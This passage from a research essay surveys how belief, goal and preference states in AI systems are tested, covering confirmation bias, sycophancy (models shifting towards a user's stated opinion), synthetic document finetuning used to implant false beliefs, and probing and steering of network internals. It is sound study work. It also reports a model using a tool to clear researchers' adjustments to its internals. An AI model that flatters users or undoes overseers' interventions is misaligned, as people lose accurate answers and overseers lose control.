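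After each new fact, the model answers yes, no or unknown. Sadhu and colleagues take the cases in which the model's last answer was yes and measure confirmation bias as the difference between its accuracy when the new fact supports that answer and its accuracy when the new fact defeats it. The table shows this difference, which can be at most 1, for some of the ten model configurations.

| Model | Gap, default reasoning | Gap, inheritance |
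|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B, extended thinking | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Of the 19 testable combinations of model and reasoning type, 17 had a statistically significant bias, although one of these, Qwen with extended thinking, had a gap of only 0.008, which is too small to matter. GPT-5.1 correctly revised its answer in only 3.5% of the default-reasoning cases in which it should have changed from yes. Extended thinking almost removed Qwen's bias in default reasoning, but GPT-5-mini, which also reasons before answering, still had a gap of 0.67.

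A model that said yes to everything would have a gap of 1 on this measure without being attached to its earlier answers. The comparison doesn't include the reverse case, in which a model has said no and then learns something that supports yes. GPT-5.1 doesn't say yes to everything, since it got at least 93% of the easy inheritance questions right, but a tendency to say yes might still explain part of its gap in default reasoning.

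In the default conversations, Sadhu and colleagues also asked whether each new fact strengthened or weakened the case for the answer. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95% of the weakening facts but revised its answer in only 20% of those cases. For the update-resistance test, the last two sections suggested checking that an agent has taken in the evidence before concluding that a persistent state is a goal. GPT-5-mini would pass this check and keep its answer, so the test would classify the answer as a goal, even though nobody gave the model a reason to want a Kitylu to be Deraw.

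The two answers may not come from a single belief. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect of the new fact first, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy on weakening facts fell from 97% to 26%. The model reliably recognised contrary evidence only when it had just answered the other question. If a model's answers to two questions about the same matter can differ this much, an observer has to establish that it has a stable state before testing whether that state resists evidence.

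### A model that dropped its prior

The opposite failure appears in *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that looks for surprising patterns in data. To do this, the system estimates how strongly a model believes a hypothesis before and after an experiment by asking the model many times whether the hypothesis is true and using the proportion of yes answers.

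In a test added in February 2026, GPT-4o initially gave a probability of 0.96 that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. After it received 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its probability fell to 0.51.

If the facts are equally strong, they cancel out, and the probability should stay at 0.96. Some fall may be reasonable, because 25 contrary facts are surprising if health really does predict lifespan. But the size of this fall implies that GPT-4o gave its prior almost no weight. If we treat the prior as a count of earlier facts, as in the Beta examples, it was worth about one fact.

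Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the model relied entirely on the information in the prompt, and suggest that this is probably because it was trained to follow instructions. They tested one hypothesis on one model, so their result can't show how common the behaviour is.

GPT-4o's belief came from training, and the new facts were all in the prompt. In DERELAB, the rules, the exceptions and the model's own earlier answers were all in the conversation. Models may keep to an answer they have already given but give little weight to an opinion they have not yet stated. An experimenter could test this by presenting the 50 health facts under two conditions, one where the model has already answered the question in the same conversation and one where it has not.

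### Three routes for the evidence

A language model stores what it learned in training in its weights, the numbers that determine how it processes text. Evidence that a user adds to a conversation can change the model's belief there, but it doesn't change the weights. GPT-4o's probability of 0.51 therefore lasted only while the 50 facts were in its prompt, and in a new conversation it would start from about 0.96 again.

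Documents that a model retrieves from a search engine or database also enter through the prompt, but they have sources and may disagree. A model that ignores a document may be resisting evidence or reasonably discounting its source. Among the studies Jhang describes, Schuster and colleagues found that models favor claims from institutions over claims from individuals and social media, but that this preference reverses if the less credible source repeats its claim several times. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models were barely better than chance at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones, and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability.

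Repeating a claim adds no evidence if every copy comes from the same source. If a model's state changes after it reads the fifth copy of a social media post, an observer learns that the state can change, but not that it changes for good reasons.

Further training changes a model's weights to make the training text more probable, whether or not that text is true. It can therefore change a belief that arguments in a conversation failed to change. It can also change a goal, because developers use training to shape what models try to do as well as what they know. A state that changes only with further training could be either a belief or a goal.

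These differences explain why the same state can resist evidence in the prompt but change under training. An argument in the prompt has to outweigh the influence of the weights, whereas training changes the weights themselves. A model that repeats a false claim because its prompt contains it might drop the claim once the prompt changes, while a model that makes the same claim because of its training might keep making it whatever a user says.

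### Facts implanted by training

Researchers can create such beliefs on purpose. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues (2025) tried to make models believe false claims and then measured how deep these beliefs went. They compared three methods: stating the claim in the prompt, editing the part of the weights that seemed to store the relevant knowledge, and training the model on documents, written by another language model, that treated the claim as true. They call the last method synthetic document finetuning.

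A model might learn to repeat a sentence without believing it in any deeper sense, so researchers tested implanted facts in three ways. They checked whether the model used a fact in related problems, such as a rough estimate several logical steps away, and whether it still held to the fact after scrutinising it or being challenged directly. They also used probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activations, to see whether the model represented the fact the way it represents things it really knows.

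Prompting and direct editing did not implant facts deeply. Training on synthetic documents often did, producing beliefs that behaved much like the model's genuine knowledge. This training failed for facts that contradict basic knowledge of the world. The resulting beliefs were brittle, and the model represented them internally in a different way from its genuine knowledge.

The successful cases are a clear counterexample to the update-resistance test. The experimenters know that the fact entered the model as a belief, because the documents described it as true and did not ask the model to bring anything about. If the model then defends the fact against a user's objections, the test would count it as a goal.

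The failures fit the idea that a belief should follow the evidence as a whole. A claim about a minor historical event conflicts with little else that a model knows, so the model's other knowledge gives little support to a challenge in conversation. A claim that contradicts basic physics conflicts with much of what the model learned in training, and the model can find these conflicts itself by scrutinising the claim. An implanted fact is therefore easier to dislodge if it contradicts more of what the model knows. Beliefs behave this way, whereas a preference for sun is no harder to keep when it usually rains.

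### Opinions and instructions

Some sentences change a model's forecast without giving it much evidence. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree too readily with the user. They asked models to judge how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether people in a given country would accept it. The models saw the same evidence with no opinion added, with a statement that a named person believed a particular answer, and with a statement that the user believed it.

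An opinion can be evidence, so a model that shifts its forecast towards the user's view may be updating reasonably. Attributing the opinion to a named stranger instead controls for this. If the user's opinion shifts the forecast more than the stranger's, the difference probably comes from who is speaking.

Atwell and colleagues measured shifts in log odds. The extra shift for the user's opinion was 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.08 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.16 for the smallest Llama model they tested. If the logarithms are natural, these extra shifts multiply the odds by about 1.07, 1.08 and 3.2. A user might sometimes know more than a stranger, which would justify part of the difference, but this is harder to argue when the question is whether a stranger's action was moral.

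Sycophancy sometimes brought the models' probabilities closer to the Bayesian answer. If a model had updated too little on the evidence, the user's opinion could push it in the right direction. An observer who saw only the final probability might conclude that the model had responded correctly to the evidence, when part of the change came from a wish to agree with the user or a habit of doing so.

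Atwell and colleagues then trained the smallest Llama model on its own most consistent answers. The extra effect of the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the effect of the stranger's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66. The model had learned to treat the two speakers more alike, but its answers still shifted a lot in response to opinions.

However, a goal in a prompt depends on instructions, not opinions. Suppose a language model controls the heater in the cold house. Its prompt contains a claim that the heater warms the room 95% of the time and an instruction to keep the room warm. The owner can then send the model either a record of 100 nights with the heater on, 80 of which were warm, or a request to keep the electricity bill low instead. If the model gives the stated 95% the same weight as 20 nights of experience, it should respond as follows.

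| | After the record of 100 nights | After the request for a low bill |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of warmth with the heater on | Falls from 0.95 to about 0.83 | Stays at 0.95 |
| What the model tries to achieve | A warm room | A low bill |

Here the belief responds to evidence, while a one-sentence instruction is enough to cancel the goal. This would surprise an observer who expected goals to be hard to change. The update-resistance test would still classify both states correctly, because it uses only the record of nights.

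How easily a sentence can change a model's belief or goal depends more on whether it came from the prompt or from training than on which of the two it is. If the owner wrote, "Sorry, I misread the manual, it's 60 times in 100," the model should drop its forecast of 0.95 just as quickly. But developers train chat models to refuse certain dangerous requests, and a user usually can't change that by telling the model to stop refusing. Facts learned in training, like trained goals, can survive a long argument.

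Comparing how a model responds to evidence and to instructions is therefore more useful than noting whether it yields or resists. But an observer has to be able to tell evidence from instructions, and many sentences are both. For example, Cho and Koshiyama's warning to GPT-5.4 combined information about AI systems with an order to correct for it, so the model may have lowered its estimates in response to either.

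One way to tell whether a model is responding to evidence or following an instruction is to vary what makes each kind of message effective. Evidence should count for more when there is more of it or its source is more reliable, so a record of 100 nights should move the forecast further than a record of three, and a reading from a good thermometer further than a rumour. An instruction should count for more when the person giving it has the authority to do so. The owner's request for a low bill should change what the model does, but the same request from a passing neighbour should not, however accurate the neighbour usually is. In Jhang's results, most models moved less on hearsay, which shows some of the sensitivity to reliability that a belief should have. In the sycophancy results, the forecast changed with who was speaking, as it would if the model were following instructions.

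Some states respond to neither kind of message. Suppose a model recommends the heater whatever the records show and whatever anyone tells it about heaters. Training may have given it a false belief that the heater works 95 times in 100, or a goal of getting people to use it. To tell which, the observer can keep the heater the same and change what the user wants. A model with the belief should recommend the heater to someone who wants a warm bedroom and advise against it for someone who wants a cold wine cellar, while a model with the goal would recommend it to both. A model that merely has a habit of mentioning heaters would also recommend it to both, so the observer would have to check whether the model finds new ways to promote the heater when its usual recommendation fails.

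## Applying the tests to representations inside a network

The language model experiments described so far examined the models' statements and choices, but a false belief, a goal and a habit can all produce the same sentence. An observer with access to the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, can change one component and see which choices and forecasts change with it.

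No published study seems to have run the full controllability test or the full update-resistance test on a component of a trained network. Several groups have done part of this by changing a component and recording what the network then chose. A few have also recorded something close to a forecast, or shown the network something close to contrary evidence.

### A procedure for one component

A layer of a network might hold 1,000 activations for each word it reads. These numbers are the coordinates of a point, and moving the point in a particular direction may correspond to something meaningful, such as a warmer room. A linear probe searches for such a direction. From the activations h it calculates

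score = w · h + b,

and the observer trains the weights w, one for each activation, until the score predicts something already known, such as which option the agent chose. Adding a multiple of w to the activations raises the score and so strengthens whatever the probe has found. Subtracting the part of h that lies along w removes it. Researchers call such changes steering.

Suppose an observer suspects that a direction in the heater agent's network stores its goal of a warm room. They could test this in four steps:

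1. **Find the direction.** Train a probe on many situations and check it on new ones. Train a second probe on the agent's raw input, to see how much a probe could work out without the network's help.
2. **Change it.** Strengthen the direction and remove it, at several strengths. Do the same with random directions of equal length.
3. **Record choices and forecasts.** Note how often the agent turns the heater on, its forecasts of warmth with the heater on and off, and its forecast of sun, which it cannot influence.
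4. **Supply contrary evidence.** Show the agent a long run of cold rooms with the heater on and a long run of rainy days, then repeat the measurements.

Small changes are safer in the second step. According to *Why Steering Works* (2026), the log-odds of a model giving a preferred answer rise roughly linearly with steering strength until the steering pushes the activations outside their normal range. Within that range, each extra unit of steering multiplies the odds by about the same factor, so the observer can compare the effects on warmth and sun by comparing odds.

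The next table shows what to expect when the observer strengthens each of five kinds of state. A plan is the agent's prediction of its own next steps. A value estimate is its prediction of how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. The house also has a fireplace, which is more trouble to use than the heater.

| State | Use of the heater | Forecast of warmth, heater on | Forecast of sun | After the contrary evidence | Same results as |
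|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal of a warm room | Rises | Unchanged | Unchanged | Agent lights the fire more than usual | No other row |
| Optimistic belief that things go well | Unchanged or falls | Rises | Rises | Forecasts return to normal | No other row |
| Stubborn belief that things go well | Unchanged or falls | Rises | Rises | Forecasts stay high | No other row |
| Plan to turn the heater on | Rises | Unchanged | Unchanged | Agent drops the heater and lights the fire no more than usual | Value estimate |
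| High value estimate for the heater | Rises | Unchanged | Unchanged | Agent drops the heater and lights the fire no more than usual | Plan |

Heater use may fall in the two belief rows because an agent that expects the room to be warm anyway has less reason to run the heater.

The two tests cannot separate a plan from a value estimate, but an observer can do so by reading the direction without changing it. If the agent wants sun, a forecast of sun should raise its value estimate even though the agent cannot affect the weather, but the forecast gives it no reason to change its plan for the heater.

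Three other pairs look different only if the experiment is good enough:

- **Goal and plan.** Without the fireplace, agents with either state would simply stop using a heater that doesn't work.
- **Optimistic and stubborn belief.** These differ only if the evidence outweighs the prior of the first belief but not of the second.
- **Goal and stubborn belief.** If the observer cannot read action-conditional forecasts, all they may see is a state that persists. Even with the forecasts, the agent that plans by supposing it will succeed falls in the wrong row, because its goal raises its forecast of sun.

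The fourth step also needs a change that outlasts the steering. If the observer keeps adding the direction at every moment, no evidence can remove it, and even a weak belief will look resistant to updating. If they stop, the effect may vanish, and a goal will look like a belief that changed in response to evidence. Language models store a record of how they processed earlier words, so the observer can get around this by using steering to alter that record and then stopping the steering.

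### A maze network that followed an edited activation

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to find a goal inside a trained agent. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, they studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that another group had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A formula using three distances, such as the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, predicted the network's choice in 82.4% of mazes.

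About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, each laid out like a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found 11 whose high values followed the cheese. To check what the 11 channels did, they replaced the channels' values with values from a different maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affect the network mostly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

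They then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The network often headed for the matching spot in the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this effect, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at every square and calculated the average probability the network gave to each step of the direct path there. The average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are per-step probabilities, so if every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the network would follow it without a detour only about 1% of the time. Moving the real cheese redirected the network better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

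Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations. Their results fill one column of the table, the chosen action, but it is not clear in which row. An agent that wants cheese and believes it is in the bottom-left corner will go there. The edit may therefore have changed the network's belief about where the cheese was without changing its goal.

Another of their experiments supports this reading. They subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector while the network ran made it much less likely to go for the cheese. In many mazes it behaved just as it did without cheese, although in a few it did not. The vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, whereas a desire for cheese should carry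 over to cheese anywhere.

Adding the vector had no effect on how often the network went for the cheese. If the vector represented the strength of a desire, adding it should have made the network go for the cheese more often, unless the desire was already at its maximum. If it represented the presence of cheese in a certain place, adding it would make no difference to a network that had already detected the cheese. A similar vector for the top-right corner had the opposite pattern. Adding it drew the network to the corner, but subtracting it changed little, so the procedure includes both strengthening and removal.

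The maze experiments leave the forecast columns empty because the network outputs only moves. They also leave the last column empty because the researchers reapplied the edit at every step, so the network ignoring the cheese in front of it doesn't show resistance to contrary evidence.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player must push four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network that plays Sokoban well although its designers gave it no explicit model of the game. They trained one probe to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which side. They trained another to predict whether the agent would later push a box off the square and in which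 direction.

Each probe received only the 32 activations that a layer holds for its square, and it did far better than a probe that received the board itself. Together, the probes' predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network built these routes from both ends and often corrected them. In one level, it first routed a box down a corridor, which would have blocked the agent's way to another box, and then changed to a longer route. The routes became more accurate when Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before it could act.

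To find out whether the agent follows these routes, they built levels that could be solved by a short route or a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and also added the direction for the first move of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table compares their probes with random directions for each of the network's three layers.

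| Layer | Agent takes the long path, probe | Agent takes the long path, random | Box takes the long route, probe | Box takes the long route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions varied widely in how often they worked. In the third layer, the standard deviation for the agent's path was 37.9 points, so some random directions must have worked often. The 200 levels of each type were 25 designs, each in eight orientations. The gap between the probes and the random directions is still wide in every layer.

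This fills the first cell of the plan row. Because a trial counted as a success only if the agent solved the level, the results also show that the researchers could change the route while the agent still got every box onto a target. The intervention seems not to have damaged whatever stores the goal of filling the targets.

Bush and colleagues also give examples that bear on how plans respond to contrary evidence. In five levels, they added a wall across the planned route after the agent had started, and in all five the plan changed to a route that avoided the wall. In five others, they removed a wall to open a shorter route. The plan switched to the shorter route in three and stayed the same in two. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching. The old route still works after a wall is removed, so the removal isn't really contrary evidence, and the two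 unchanged plans don't make the plan look like a goal. The levels were hand-picked, so these counts are not success rates.

When the agent was removed from the board, leaving nobody to push the boxes, the probes still found routes from boxes to targets. If the routes are forecasts of what will happen to the boxes, the network is predicting events that cannot occur, and under the controllability test this would count as a biased belief. The routes may instead describe how a box could reach a target if someone pushed it. The earlier planner's forecast was also conditional on its success. The network never saw a board without a player in training, and in some levels without a player the route disappeared after many steps. To fill the sun column for a plan, an observer therefore has to make sure that the agent can tell what it controls.

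### When a direction counts as a belief

Language models can state forecasts, so an observer can fill more of the table for them. But a direction that predicts a model's answers isn't necessarily a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** The answers that a probe reads from the representation should be mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
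- **Coherence.** The answers should be consistent. If a probe reads that Paris is in France, it should also read that "Paris is not in France" is false.
- **Uniformity.** The same direction should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the representation when it decides what to write.

Herrmann and Levinstein use probes from an earlier study to show why accuracy alone is not enough. The probes had classified simple statements correctly more than 80% of the time. When they added negated sentences about common facts, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes had picked up a property that correlated with truth in the original data but was not truth. Other properties could also correlate with truth, such as being easy to check online.

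If most of the true statements in a probe's training data are pleasant, the probe may learn to detect pleasantness instead of truth. A study of optimism would then find optimism that comes from the probe rather than the network. The training data should therefore include many unpleasant truths and pleasant falsehoods.

The accuracy criterion need not exclude optimistic beliefs, even though they are inaccurate. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest first testing a method on settled facts, to establish that it can find beliefs at all, and then using it to look for systematic errors.

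Use is the hardest criterion to check. Their example is a model that knows it is raining and that the person it advises wants to stay dry, so it recommends an umbrella rather than a newspaper. If an observer reverses the model's representation of the claim that umbrellas keep people dry, the advice should get worse. To predict this, the observer has to know what the model is trying to do, which is the same problem as in the case of Ada and Ben. A model that wants to deceive people will also do better with true beliefs, but it will act quite differently from an honest one.

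An observer can partly avoid the problem by setting the goal in the prompt, as with the warm bedroom and the cold wine cellar. Weakening the model's belief that umbrellas keep people dry should make it recommend them less often to someone who wants to stay dry and more often to someone who wants to get wet. Weakening a liking for umbrellas should make it recommend them less often to both.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a belief should change over time. They note that a model's beliefs can change in training or within a conversation, and that probes had not yet tracked either kind of change in any sophisticated way. Their criteria therefore cover a belief's truth and use but include nothing like the update-resistance test.

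### Probes for what a model prefers

The most thorough search for a preference inside a language model is by Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and let each model choose which to do. They calculated a utility for every task from these choices, then trained a linear probe to predict the utility from the model's activations at the end of the prompt. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When they left a whole topic out of the training data, the correlations on that topic were still about 0.83 and 0.87.

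A probe could do this by recognising the topic. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on the output of a separate network that encodes what a text is about, and it predicted less well. They also told Gemma to play an evil character. The first probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than harmless ones on average when Gemma was its usual self, and 1.15 points higher when it played the evil character. The text-only probe scored harmful tasks lower in both cases. What the first probe detected therefore changed with the character's preferences, although the tasks were the same.

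They next added the direction to the words of one task and subtracted it from the words of the other. Across the range of steering strengths shown, the rate at which Gemma chose the first task rose steadily from about 1% to about 99%. Random directions of the same size had no effect. They chose how wide a range to show after looking at the results, so the two end points are weaker evidence than the steady rise between them. When both tasks were harmless and only one was steered, subtracting the direction could completely determine the choice, but adding it gave only a small boost, perhaps because the model already rated most ordinary tasks highly.

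This again fills the first column of the table but not the forecast columns. A high value estimate for a task would affect choices in the same way as a goal, as would a false belief that the task will be easy if the model prefers easy tasks. Instructions such as "you adore cheese" shifted the scores and the choices together, with a correlation of about 0.95 on the tasks they concerned. A goal set by a prompt should respond this way, but an instruction isn't evidence, so this result doesn't belong in the last column.

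Some directions change only the tone of what a model writes. In *Negative Before Positive* (2026), adding a direction for good news to three small models moved neutral prompts towards a positive tone. A model's tone can become more cheerful without its choices changing or its forecasts rising, so the observer has to measure all three.

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) comes nearest to a controllability test on an internal direction. Berg and Kaiser built the direction by averaging a model's activations over short passages about states such as contentment and relief, and subtracting the average for passages about states such as distress and dread. The model then wrote about its time in two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", and chose one to continue in.

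Berg and Kaiser first steered the model while it wrote about one of the zones. Positive steering made its descriptions of that zone more cheerful, and those words alone made it more likely to choose the zone, even when it processed the text again without steering. To rule out the influence of the words, in a second design they had the model write everything without steering, then process the same text again with steering only during the passages about one of the zones. When the model chose, the steering was off and the text was the same in every condition, so only the stored record of how it had processed the text differed. Five of the seven models still tended to choose the positively steered zone and avoid the negatively steered one, more strongly as the steering got stronger.

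Random directions had much smaller effects, as did directions for contrasts such as indoor and outdoor. The researchers also asked which zone the model would rather avoid, and the effect reversed in every model that had shown one. The reversal rules out a general tendency to name the steered zone. OptimismBench's Skew score lacks this control.

Berg and Kaiser's results on other people matter most for the controllability test. They asked the model which zone a person called Sam, who had never been to either, would choose. The model doesn't control Sam's choice, so a goal of the model's own should not affect this prediction. But steering changed the prediction at least as much as it changed the model's own choice. They also rewrote the passages to describe visits by someone called Maya. Steering her visits changed the model's choice about as much as steering its own visits had, with ratios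 of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in the three models they tested. They conclude that steering mainly gives the zone a value that applies to anyone choosing.

By the table's criteria, this looks more like a belief that Zone K7 is pleasant than a goal of being there. But a model with that goal would make the same prediction about Sam if it assumed that everyone shared its preferences. Also, the prediction is about a choice rather than an outcome. A cleaner check would ask the model for the probability of something that matters to it but that it cannot affect, such as sun in Zone K7 tomorrow, and compare its answers across zones.

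Berg and Kaiser also report a partial result on contrary evidence. They applied negative steering while the model reprocessed text in which it had described a zone cheerfully. This could reverse the model's preference, so the stored state outweighed the words. The steering was off by the time the model expressed its preference, which avoids the problem of researchers reapplying an edit at every step. However, the words were only the model's own description, and a stronger test would add reports from many visitors who found the zone unpleasant.

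In a last experiment, one model, OLMo-2-32B, had a tool that cleared any adjustment to its internals. It used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, about 7% under random steering and 4 to 5% under positive steering. Smith's definition of desire requires a state that leads its holder to do something about it, and the negative state met this requirement. The model didn't seek out positive steering reliably more often than it tried the tool when it had experienced no steering.

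### Features that a network does not use

A probe can find a feature that plays little or no part in what the network does. When Berg and Kaiser repeated their experiment on OLMo at several stages of its training, they found almost the same direction for positive and negative states in the base model as in the finished one, but the base model's choices hardly depended on it. The dependence appeared mainly during direct preference optimisation, a form of post-training in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

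The layer where a feature is easiest to read may not be the layer where steering it has the most effect. In Gemma, Gilg and colleagues' probe predicted preferences best at layer 32, but steering had its largest effect at layer 23. An observer who steered only at the layer with the most accurate probe could wrongly conclude that the network hardly uses the feature.

Steering addresses this objection but raises another, because pushing activations far enough may produce behaviour that the network would never otherwise show. Mini and colleagues' replacement experiment is a useful example because it inserted activations that the same network had produced in another maze. Removing a direction also helps. If the network never uses a feature, removing it should leave the network's choices and forecasts unchanged.

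### Networks that output no forecasts

The maze network outputs moves, so an observer has no forecast to read. They could force the agent to take each action in turn and train a probe to predict the result from the activations that follow. As in the Sokoban study, they would need a second probe that sees only the board for comparison, because a probe with enough data might learn to make the forecast itself. They would also need an uncontrollable event that affects how well the agent does its task. If the weather has no effect on the task, training gives the network no reason to store a forecast of it, and the observer would learn nothing from finding that steering didn't change that forecast.

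We can sometimes use an agent's choice in place of its forecast. Suppose a maze has a door that is open 40% of the time, whatever the agent does. The route through the door takes 10 steps to the cheese if the door is open, and 30 if it is shut and the agent has to walk back. Another route always takes 20. Trying the door takes 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 22 steps on average, so an agent that knows the true odds and wants to reach the cheese quickly takes the other route. An agent that thinks the door is open 73% of the time expects about 15 steps and tries the door.

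Both routes lead to the cheese, so wanting the cheese more gives the agent no reason to switch. If strengthening a direction makes the agent try the door, the direction has probably raised the agent's forecast that the door is open. A liking for doors would have the same effect, so the test should also include a door that never leads anywhere useful. With this design, someone could run a controllability test on the 11 cheese channels without asking the network anything, although they would first have to train the network on mazes with doors.

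### One direction with two roles

A single feature may affect both a network's expectations and its goals. Gilg and colleagues trained their probe only on choices between tasks, but it also separated true statements from false ones. The average scores for true and false statements differed by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a random true statement would score higher than a random false one about 91% of the time in Gemma and 82% in Qwen.

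This could mean that the direction stores a mixture of liking and believing, or that the models prefer to say true things, as their developers train them to. Asking the model to lie would not show which explanation is right. The scores might reverse if the models prefer to say true things, but the probe based only on the text also reversed its scores for true and false statements under an instruction to lie. A better test would be to strengthen the direction while the model reads about a possible event, such as rain, and then ask the model how likely the event is. If its estimate rises, the direction affects more than preferences.

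If a direction affects both belief and desire, the observer can estimate the size of each effect. Before steering, the heater agent pays up to 0.5 units for electricity, because it believes the heater raises the probability of warmth by 0.5 and it values warmth at 1 unit. Suppose that after steering it pays up to 0.9, and that it forecasts warmth with probability 0.9 with the heater on and 0.3 with it off. It now believes the heater adds 0.6, so it must value warmth at 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 units. Steering has multiplied the heater's believed effect by 1.2 and the value of warmth by 1.5, which together account for the 1.8-fold rise in the price the agent will pay.

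The calculation works only if the agent chooses using the same forecasts it reports. Designers can make this easier by keeping beliefs and desires separate from the start. The network in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) predicts where other agents are heading, using one channel for their beliefs and another for their desires. Its designers can change the belief that a place is open, or the desire to go there, while holding the other channel fixed, and check the new prediction against a simulated agent whose belief or desire has changed in the same way. The network describes other agents' goals, not its own, and its designers built the two channels into it.
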